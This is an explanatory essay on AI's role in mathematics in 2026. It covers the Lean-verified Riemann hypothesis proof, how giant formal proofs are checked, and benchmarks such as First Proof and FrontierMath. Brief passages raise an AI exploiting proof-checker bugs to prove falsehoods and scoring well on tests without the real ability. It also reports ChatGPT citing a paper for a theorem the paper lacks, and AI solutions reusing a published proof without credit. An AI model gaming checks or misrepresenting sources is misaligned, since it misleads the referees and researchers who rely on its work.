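Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the easiest version of the hypothesis. Suppose that each whole number $x$ had a chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, independently of the others. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to $n$ differs from the number you would then expect by at most about $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Up to one million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is about 130, well below $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1000$.

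Riemann's own version is about the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac1{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The sum runs over the whole numbers and the product over the primes, which is why the function carries information about primes. Both formulas work when the real part of $s$ is above 1, and there is a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at $-2,-4,-6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$.

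The two versions agree because each zero adds a wobble to the count of primes. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the error in the estimate grows roughly like $n^\theta$. Before October 2026 nobody had proved such a bound for any $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis showed that the zeros lie within $\tfrac38$ of the line $\tfrac12$, so the bound holds with $\theta = \tfrac78$. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the October theorem allows an error of about $10^{21}$ in that count, and the full hypothesis would cut this to about $10^{12}$. Aaronson thinks the October result already had most of the consequences for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, less than two weeks after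 its release.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his proof on 20 November in a short note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The approach descends from work on a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns solutions of polynomial equations in finite number systems. André Weil proved that version in the 1940s, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument. Stepanov's method is to build an auxiliary function that equals zero at every solution. A function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, but a zero counts $m$ times if the function's first $m-1$ derivatives also vanish there. So if every solution counts $m$ times,

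$$\text{number of solutions}\ \le\ \frac{D}{m}.$$

Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it is hard to see what could play the part of the multiplicity $m$ in the original problem.

Alpöge began with a toy setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, one of them already new and, in his word, "shocking". He wanted to combine them, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example involves theta lifts, which carry automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) from one group of symmetries to another. He and Claude looked at chaining lifts so that each would imitate a unit of multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt X$, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

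His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that used a Stepanov determinant, to 16 November. The answer was certainly not in print beforehand, but some of the groundwork was. In March Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human–AI hybrids would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. The proof came from such a hybrid, though if Alpöge's account is right, it was lopsided by the end. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so other evidence about who contributed what would be useful.

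### Seventeen million lines and no readable proof

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Williams thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has 2.5 million lines and more than 700 contributors, according to Hales. Alpöge's attempt at a written version came to over 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*) and felt it would be inappropriate to dump it on other mathematicians (Cutts, 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*).

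Lance Fortnow had described the beginnings of this practice in September on Computational Complexity (2026). He wrote that people were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written it up in a form others could follow. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

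The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the code isn't a proof at all, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it has to give them insight. Under Riehl's proposed rule, it also wouldn't be called a proof until referees have a readable version to vet. These are reasonable objections to calling the code a proof, but they give no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude have met the milestone if it is that AI helps to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet if it is a proof that mathematicians can read and referee.

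### How to check a proof that nobody has read

Two things could go wrong with a Lean proof of this size. The code might prove something other than what it appears to prove, or the checking software might have a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, set out four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the answers for this one. In practice the work has five steps:

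1. Read the formal statement. Mathlib already had one for the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. In words, it says that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the numbers $-2,-4,-6,\dots$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. The exception for 1 is harmless. The real function has no value there, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere.
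2. Compile the code. Lean turns the source files into a complete low-level proof and reports an error if a step fails. This can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend one with 96 processor cores. All 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled without errors, as Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement.
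3. List the axioms. A Lean file can add an axiom of its own, even one that simply asserts the theorem, and the code will still compile. A standard command reveals every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three usual ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows a choice of an element from any nonempty collection, and the third is a technical rule for treating equivalent objects as equal.
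4. Compare the statements. A large project could contain a definition that differs slightly from Mathlib's. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports nothing except Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
5. Check the finished proof with other software. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to examine every step. To guard against bugs in the kernel, people export the proof as plain data, which cannot run hidden commands, and give it to checkers that other programmers wrote. One of these, nanoda, accepted the Riemann proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes to accept all 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions, theorems and so on that make up the export).

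The last step mattered more than usual in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that a burst of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Aaronson points out that past kernel bugs had allowed proofs of 0=1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. He wrote con-leche in response to the bugs, and it comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The proof rests on ordinary set theory, so it also addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might be faulty.

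On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Lean's official kernel had accepted it, as had the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron and several third-party programs. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they would not be enough on their own. But he published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. The proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had wrongly accepted it, which is much less likely than an unnoticed mistake in an ordinary refereed paper.

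Alpöge's code also proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes fall into sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland notes that "generalized Riemann hypothesis" here refers only to these functions. There is also an extended version, which Alpöge expects to prove with more time.

### When the formal statement is the weak point

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check for fidelity because it is short, rests on definitions that experts had already examined, and predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. Other theorems are harder. Xena gives a small example, a one-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a,b,c$ and every $n\ge3$. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and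 $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics would notice this error.

They would find it much harder to notice a similar slip in a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathlib doesn't yet contain the definitions the statement needs, and in November a draft of it relied on more than 10,000 extra lines of code. Somebody has to read those lines before a Lean proof of the conjecture will mean much.

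Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Xena argues that the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, because a mistake in one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This is good evidence, though a different mistake could make a statement too easy to prove.

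Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena counts around 38 where the code contains no statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

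Some milestones will still need human judges. In the Yang–Mills problem, for example, people have to agree on which properties a quantum theory must have before anyone can prove that it exists, which can't be done with a proof checker. A famous conjecture therefore works best as a milestone when experts have vetted a formal statement of it in advance.

### Is it a warning sign?

Yudkowsky says that until November, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks this explanation fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other challenge. He then argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the task "make AI better at making AI". He compares the result to a company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium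 enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a weapon, though the same process might soon produce something deadly.

The first part is fairly strong, since naming a target in advance is the best protection against cherry-picking. But it doesn't show that the hypothesis was as hard as its reputation. The October theorem had been public for only six weeks when Alpöge and Claude finished, and both arguments may rely heavily on one approach that humans had missed. P versus NP, which Aaronson had always thought should rank first, is still open.

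The opposing view is that the skill may stay within fields where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky already limits his claim to things one can test, so the disagreement is over how much that covers. Lean gives an AI system feedback quickly and with little compute, and it is extremely hard to fool. In 2025, Litt listed unclear rewards among the obstacles to autonomous research, but that obstacle hardly exists in formal mathematics. The Riemann proof therefore gives little evidence about whether AI can overcome it elsewhere.

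AI research falls somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a new model scores higher, and AI could plausibly become superb at such tasks. But a serious training experiment takes far more time and money than running a proof checker, and a model can score well on a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. There is also no quick way to test whether a research direction will prove useful in two years. The proof supports Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks quite well, but it is weaker evidence that AI can take over all the work of improving AI. Similar leaps in fields with slow or unreliable feedback would make his case much stronger.

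Mathematicians have mostly drawn comparisons with games. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster called the events of September a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that November was mathematics' Move 37, a reference to a famously unexpected move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. These comparisons describe the shock well, but the history of game-playing programs is a poor guide to how far this skill will spread, because Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas Claude also writes software and does many other jobs.

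### Did the proof need new mathematics?

It is too early to tell whether the proof meets Tao's condition. In its favour, Alpöge describes one of his starting ideas as new, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". But the argument is based on Stepanov's, and theta lifts are decades old. After a very early analysis, Tao reported that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with automorphic forms. So Claude may have combined a few new ideas with a huge amount of existing theory.

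The answer also depends on what counts as new. A new combination of known tools can be very valuable, and the unit distance disproof was roughly that. A stricter reader might require a new concept that mathematicians use for other problems, which they can't do until they understand the proof. Lean can't show which steps are new, because its kernel checks a step from an old textbook the same way as one that Claude came up with. Someone could search the code for new definitions that thousands of later steps depend on, but many of these would probably be bookkeeping, and a mathematician would still have to work out which ones contain an idea.

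Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had digested them, and placed the Riemann proof last. He expects digesting it to take some time, though he thinks having a human author to ask will help. Aaronson guesses it will take years.

Simplification was quicker in the best precedent, OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Within weeks of its release, mathematicians posted ever simpler versions, as Quanta Magazine reports. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one through conversations with an OpenAI model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, starts by asking an AI to explain the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. But these mathematicians had a paper to start from, and nobody has one for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's intuition is that his proof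 "will be massively simplified, likely immediately".

Even a simple version might not settle the matter. Barreto said he was aiming for more elementary classical machinery, and the short length was a side effect. If someone does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, the existing tools may have been enough all along, and mathematicians may have prized the problem partly for a mistaken reason. Or the proof may have needed a new idea that looks obvious only in hindsight. Tao raised a related worry five days before OpenAI's announcement, warning that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

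## Unpublished problems with a deadline

Nobody keeps track of the many small questions that come up in ordinary research, so when an AI answers one, it may be repeating a proof from a paper that neither the questioner nor the referee has seen. Such repetition is unlikely to go unnoticed with famous conjectures, because specialists follow them closely. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a series of tests meant to rule out this possibility. They posted ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not yet published, and gave everyone about a week to solve them.

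### How an answer reaches an AI system

The most obvious way for a model to get an existing proof is through its training data, which includes a large part of the public internet, such as preprints, theses, lecture notes and mathematicians' websites. A model can learn an argument from any of these without retaining its source. If the model can search the web, it can also find a proof during the test, even one that appeared after its training ended.

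A theorem may also be in print in a different form, because two fields often study the same object under different names. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems have become very good at searching the literature and translating questions between formats, which makes it hard to separate these skills from problem-solving. Mathematicians can also leak their own answers by discussing unpublished work with a chatbot, since the company may keep the conversation and train on it.

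A correct proof can't show whether any of this happened, because its steps are the same whether the model worked them out or remembered them. Outsiders can't search the training data either. Copied notation is strong evidence that the model remembered a proof, but its absence means little, because language models reword text easily. A proof unlike any known one is better evidence that the model worked it out, though someone may later find an obscure source. This had already happened with several Erdős problems, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that one of Axiom Math's recent proofs turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

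A test designer has to control what the model could have seen beforehand. First Proof uses problems whose answers nobody has published. Other designers keep the questions private as well as the answers, or use only mathematics that appeared after a model's training ended.

### Ten questions in February

The First Proof team tested about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any for which the AI found an earlier answer. They switched off data sharing, but knew that Google would still keep their chats for at least 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The companies could therefore have seen the questions early, though not the team's proofs.

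On 5 February the team posted the ten questions, along with encrypted answers. The encryption let them show later that they already had the proofs, without revealing them early. The questions ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one.

The sixth question is among the easiest to explain. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices), some of them joined by edges. Give each vertex $i$ a number $x_i$, and add up $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all the edges. A set $S$ of vertices is called $\varepsilon$-light if the edges inside $S$ never contribute more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. In other words, for every choice of numbers,

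$$\sum_{\text{edges inside }S}(x_i-x_j)^2\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_{\text{all edges}}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

Is there a constant $c>0$ such that every graph with $n$ vertices has an $\varepsilon$-light set of at least $c\,\varepsilon n$ vertices, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1? In a complete graph, a set of two or more vertices is $\varepsilon$-light exactly when it has at most $\varepsilon n$ members, so a much larger set can't be guaranteed in general. The difficulty is that the same constant must work for all graphs.

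In the team's own tests, public models produced a confident proof for every question, but only the ninth and tenth were right. The team's eleven experts had tried to avoid contamination but missed it in two of the ten questions. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist on the team, had also put a sketch of the answer to the first on his website, and an internet archive had kept it, although the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

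The companies did better. OpenAI at first believed that six of its ten attempts were probably correct, but later dropped the second, leaving numbers 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, seems to have solved six, though experts disagree about one of them. *RMA* (2026), a later paper on research agents, lists no released Aletheia solution for the other four and treats them as failures. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* puts the combined total at perhaps eight, some of them only partial. Everyone who used public models solved three between them. Daniel Litt pointed out that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

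Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that AI solved most of the ten problems autonomously within a week. This is generous. OpenAI solved only five, with human help, and one of those had a near-identical precedent. Aletheia solved a majority, six, if its disputed proof is right, but nobody outside Google could check the company's claim that it worked without human intervention.

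### Human help and the work of checking

OpenAI disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT, and picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. The company conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The blogger who introduces Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this input strictly against the rules, which disallowed human mathematical input or prodding, though the organizers had no way to enforce them. Telling a model which of its ideas to pursue can save it a lot of searching, and no one can determine afterwards how much.

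Originality was even harder to judge. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," Litt told Howlett. Mohammed Abouzaid thought the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", a remark about style that doesn't show where the ideas came from.

Checking took far more work than the organizers expected. A model may overstate a real theorem it cites or bury a mistake in a tedious calculation. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one of Aletheia's two submissions on question 7. That submission contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relies on the first. Aletheia's other submission is valid. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some of the round's solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The organizers never formally graded the round. One of them, Lauren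 Williams, later put the total between six and eight in Johnson (2026), *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

### The second round

For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every test themselves. Under the rules in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a system could use only models that any member of the public could access by 28 May. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further contact. The organizers could publish its code, output and logs. Under the access rule, they turned down offers to test the most advanced internal AI models, as Harvard FAS reported. The results therefore cover only tools that a mathematician could use that month, and the best private systems may have been stronger.

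The contributors supplied proofs of up to eight pages and wrote down in advance how new and how difficult they thought each problem was. They could discuss the problems with an AI only through a service that retained no data. In preliminary tests, several strong models had 30 minutes per problem and solved none of the final ten. The organizers discarded two other candidate problems because their answers followed quickly from published work.

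The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, solve and check. ProofCouncil came from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, Moonshot from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. Thirty expert referees reviewed the solutions, which were labeled with random animal names, and at least two referees read each one. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Referees classed revisions as minor if they judged that a competent specialist could be trusted to fix the error without another review.

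| Problem | Field | Contributors' estimate of the human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Fairly quick if you know an earlier proof, perhaps years if you don't | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
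| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil solved six, Moonshot and ChatGPT five each, and Momus, which had technical faults, one. ProofCouncil produced nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organizers think it would plausibly have passed, which is probably why the main figure in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* is "six or seven". ChatGPT cost $117 for the whole set, or about $23 per problem solved, and ProofCouncil cost $3,186, or about $530.

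Human effort poorly predicted which problems the systems could solve. Problem 6 took two mathematicians months of serious work, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. But much of the mathematicians' time had gone into a larger conjecture and into working out what they could prove, while ChatGPT received the finished statement. Larry Guth spent the equivalent of less than one full-time week on problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's attempt cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the result ChatGPT had to prove.

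Problem 3 raised the question of what counts as a solution. Suppose some weights add up to 1 and each is kept independently with probability $p$, so the total kept is $p$ on average. For which values of $p$ is the following true for every choice of weights?

$$\Pr[\text{total kept}\ge p]\ \ge\ p$$

If there are two weights of $\tfrac12$ and $p$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1, you need to keep both, which has probability $p^2$. This is less than $p$, so the inequality fails. Three weights of $\tfrac13$ similarly rule out values between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$. Nobody knows the full answer below $\tfrac13$. The contributors had proved the inequality only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for $p=1/k$, and for $p=2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6, which appears to be new. The referees passed ProofCouncil's work, although neither the humans nor the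 AI had fully answered the question.

### Had the systems seen the answers?

*Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August 2026, singles out First Proof as an independent assessment on genuinely novel mathematics. Some of the problems are more novel than others. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem that Richard Schwartz published in the *Annals* in 2025. He proved that a paper strip one unit wide must be more than $\sqrt3$ units long before you can twist it into a Möbius band. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that stretch and shrink in a prescribed way. An AI would have to find its own proof, or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate the argument.

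All three successful systems adapted a proof from an earlier paper. Two of them even reused its labels, B, T, D and H, without citing the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part. The organizers write that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. Such solutions still passed because referees had to put any correct, comprehensible proof in the top two categories, however bad its citations. Problem 1 was also close to published work, and referees complained that two of the three successful solutions did not mention it. Recognizing that an old proof fits a new question is a valuable skill that mathematicians use all the time, but these passes provide little evidence about whether a model can find an argument that isn't already in the literature.

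Problem 5 is much better evidence. It concerns an equation for a randomly shaken string that gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The task was to determine whether the string can have more than one stable pattern of long-run behaviour. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, while the other three systems failed. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the contributors' and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

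The organizers concluded that AI did best when a problem resembled results in the literature. Solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hard ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Referees found missing or wrong references in at least eight of ChatGPT's ten solutions. The harnesses showed that academic teams can improve on a company's base model, though at extra cost.

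### Nine out of ten in October

The third round took place in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages and a new scoring system. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as solved. A blank earned zero. If a wrong proof costs a full point and a correct one earns a full point, then a system with probability $q$ of being right gains on average

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1,$$

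so it should submit only when $q$ is above one half. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four, so adding a harness to a model doesn't always help. Anthropic's Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and left five blank. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 (one that anyone can download and run), solved none.

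First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that each problem had been solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. Each developer's system solved two more problems than in June, if ProofCouncil is credited with the problem it lost to server errors. A gain of two could easily be luck, because a system with a 60% chance of solving each of ten problems will typically score about 1.5 above or below its average of six. The two gains also aren't independent, since ProofCouncil is built mainly on OpenAI's models. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. A safer conclusion is that public systems were able to solve most problems of this kind by October.

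Citations had also improved, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate references, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof's fourth round, planned for January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately.

Each set of problems works as a test only once, because the solutions and referee reports go online with the results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI graders that uses the second round's proofs. The test's designers had to block GitHub and First Proof's website and check the pages the AI visited. A high score on an old round is weaker evidence than the same score earned before the solutions were published, even if the developer acts in good faith.

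### FrontierMath's private questions

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024 and keeps its questions secret so that testers can reuse them. It has several hundred problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each has a definite final answer, such as a whole number or a formula, that a computer can check instantly. This avoids the work of checking answers by hand that nearly overwhelmed First Proof.

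OpenAI was an exception to the secrecy. It paid for the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions, as Abouzaid and colleagues note in the first First Proof paper. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from under 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a party to the bet with Litt, admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders can't verify that it didn't. The best check is to compare a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has with its scores on problems OpenAI has never seen.

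OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. The same model solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third round. If it had a 98% chance of solving each of those problems, the probability of missing three or more would be less than one in a thousand, so writing a research proof is evidently harder than solving a Tier 4 problem.

This may be partly because a short answer doesn't require a proof. A model can calculate a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate. This often gives the right number, but it is also how Colton came to believe his false conjecture about whole numbers. Because answers can be checked automatically, a developer can also train a model on thousands of similar questions without seeing the test. FrontierMath was a good measure of progress while scores were low, but it can no longer distinguish between the best models.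 Epoch has added a separate set of unsolved problems.

### Training only on the past

Another proposal is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date, then test whether it can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a physics version that would limit the model to what people knew in 1911 and test whether it can come up with general relativity. A mathematical version might stop at 1992, the year before Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and ask the model to prove the theorem.

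This approach is attractive because it offers a much larger sample. A tester could use every theorem of the past thirty years, including the great ones, instead of ten lemmas, and mathematicians already know which of those theorems turned out to matter. The test could also check whether the model comes up with definitions that people later found useful.

Testing whether a model can prove a past theorem using only text from before the proof would be very hard to do cleanly. Someone would have to train a large model from scratch for each date, with far less text than current models use. Old documents on the internet often include later corrections and commentary, and a single misdated page could give away an answer. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which would bring in later knowledge. The question itself can also give away part of the proof. Asking for a proof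 of Fermat's Last Theorem reveals little, since people had wanted one for centuries, but asking for a proof of the particular statement about elliptic curves that Wiles used would reveal his approach.

An easier version tests existing models on theorems that appeared after their training data ended. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the RealMath benchmark, which does this with recent papers. The benchmark needs a continuing supply of new theorems because newer models are trained on more recent material, and it only works if the model can't search the web. A theorem may also have circulated in talks or a thesis long before the paper appeared. First Proof's method is therefore more reliable for a single test, while the cut-off method is better suited to tracking models over many years.

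### Which parts of research are in the sample

Every First Proof question has a known answer that is only a few pages long. This excludes problems that are too hard for anyone and those that need a hundred pages. Asking an AI to prove a statement also implies that the statement is true and that a proof is within reach. Researchers often work for months without knowing either.

The choice of problems, however, lowers the scores. The team looked for questions that required nonstandard insight, and several good models had failed to solve each of the June problems in preliminary tests. A mathematician who gives an AI the routine lemmas from a typical paper should see a higher success rate than First Proof reports. If the organizers screen each new set against better models, scores could also stay flat while AI improves.

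First Proof tests only the last stage of research, as its organizers say. Someone else has already chosen the question, found the right definitions and judged the answer worth having. The organizers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI could do those things. Success at First Proof is therefore evidence that an AI can answer well-posed questions, but not that it could have written the paper the lemma came from.

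Ten questions are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system solves seven out of ten, its true success rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Seventy out of a hundred would narrow this to between about 60% and 79%. But a hundred questions would be hard to collect and check, because a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable ones a year, and the June round needed 30 referees for 39 solutions.

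Larger problem sets usually go back to asking for short answers. One benchmark listed in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, and each question has a single well-defined answer. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest drawing equations at random and asking an AI to solve each one or prove that solving it is intrinsically hard. The supply would be unlimited and nobody could have published most of the answers, though few mathematicians would care about a typical equation.

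## Success rates on lists of open problems

First Proof's questions all had answers that somebody already knew. Mathematicians also keep lists of problems that nobody has solved, and running an AI system through a whole list shows how often it fails, which a single success can't. When OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, it described them as "a selection" and didn't say how many problems its model had attempted, so readers can't calculate the hit rate (problems solved divided by problems attempted). It would be 50% if the model had tried twenty problems and 0.5% if it had tried two thousand.

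The number of tries at each problem matters too. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries works is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a $p=1\%$ chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. In his interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt guessed that the models of the time could solve some mildly interesting conjectures if they had about a million attempts at each. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds once in a million tries would also solve about 63% of such problems. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts per problem. Nobody could read a million proofs, so this approach works only where a computer can check the answers.

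### The Erdős problems and the announcement of October 2025

Paul Erdős scattered his questions across more than 1,500 papers and many other sources. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and he often had to decide what an ambiguous question should say. Quanta Magazine reports that he hoped modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". People were making steady progress before AI contributed. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed status from open to solved, or five to six a month, though some had been solved years earlier.

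In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in *AI and Math State of the Art*, and had made progress on eleven more. In fact, the model had found ten papers that already contained the solutions. Finding a published solution to a problem listed as open is called literature rediscovery. Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

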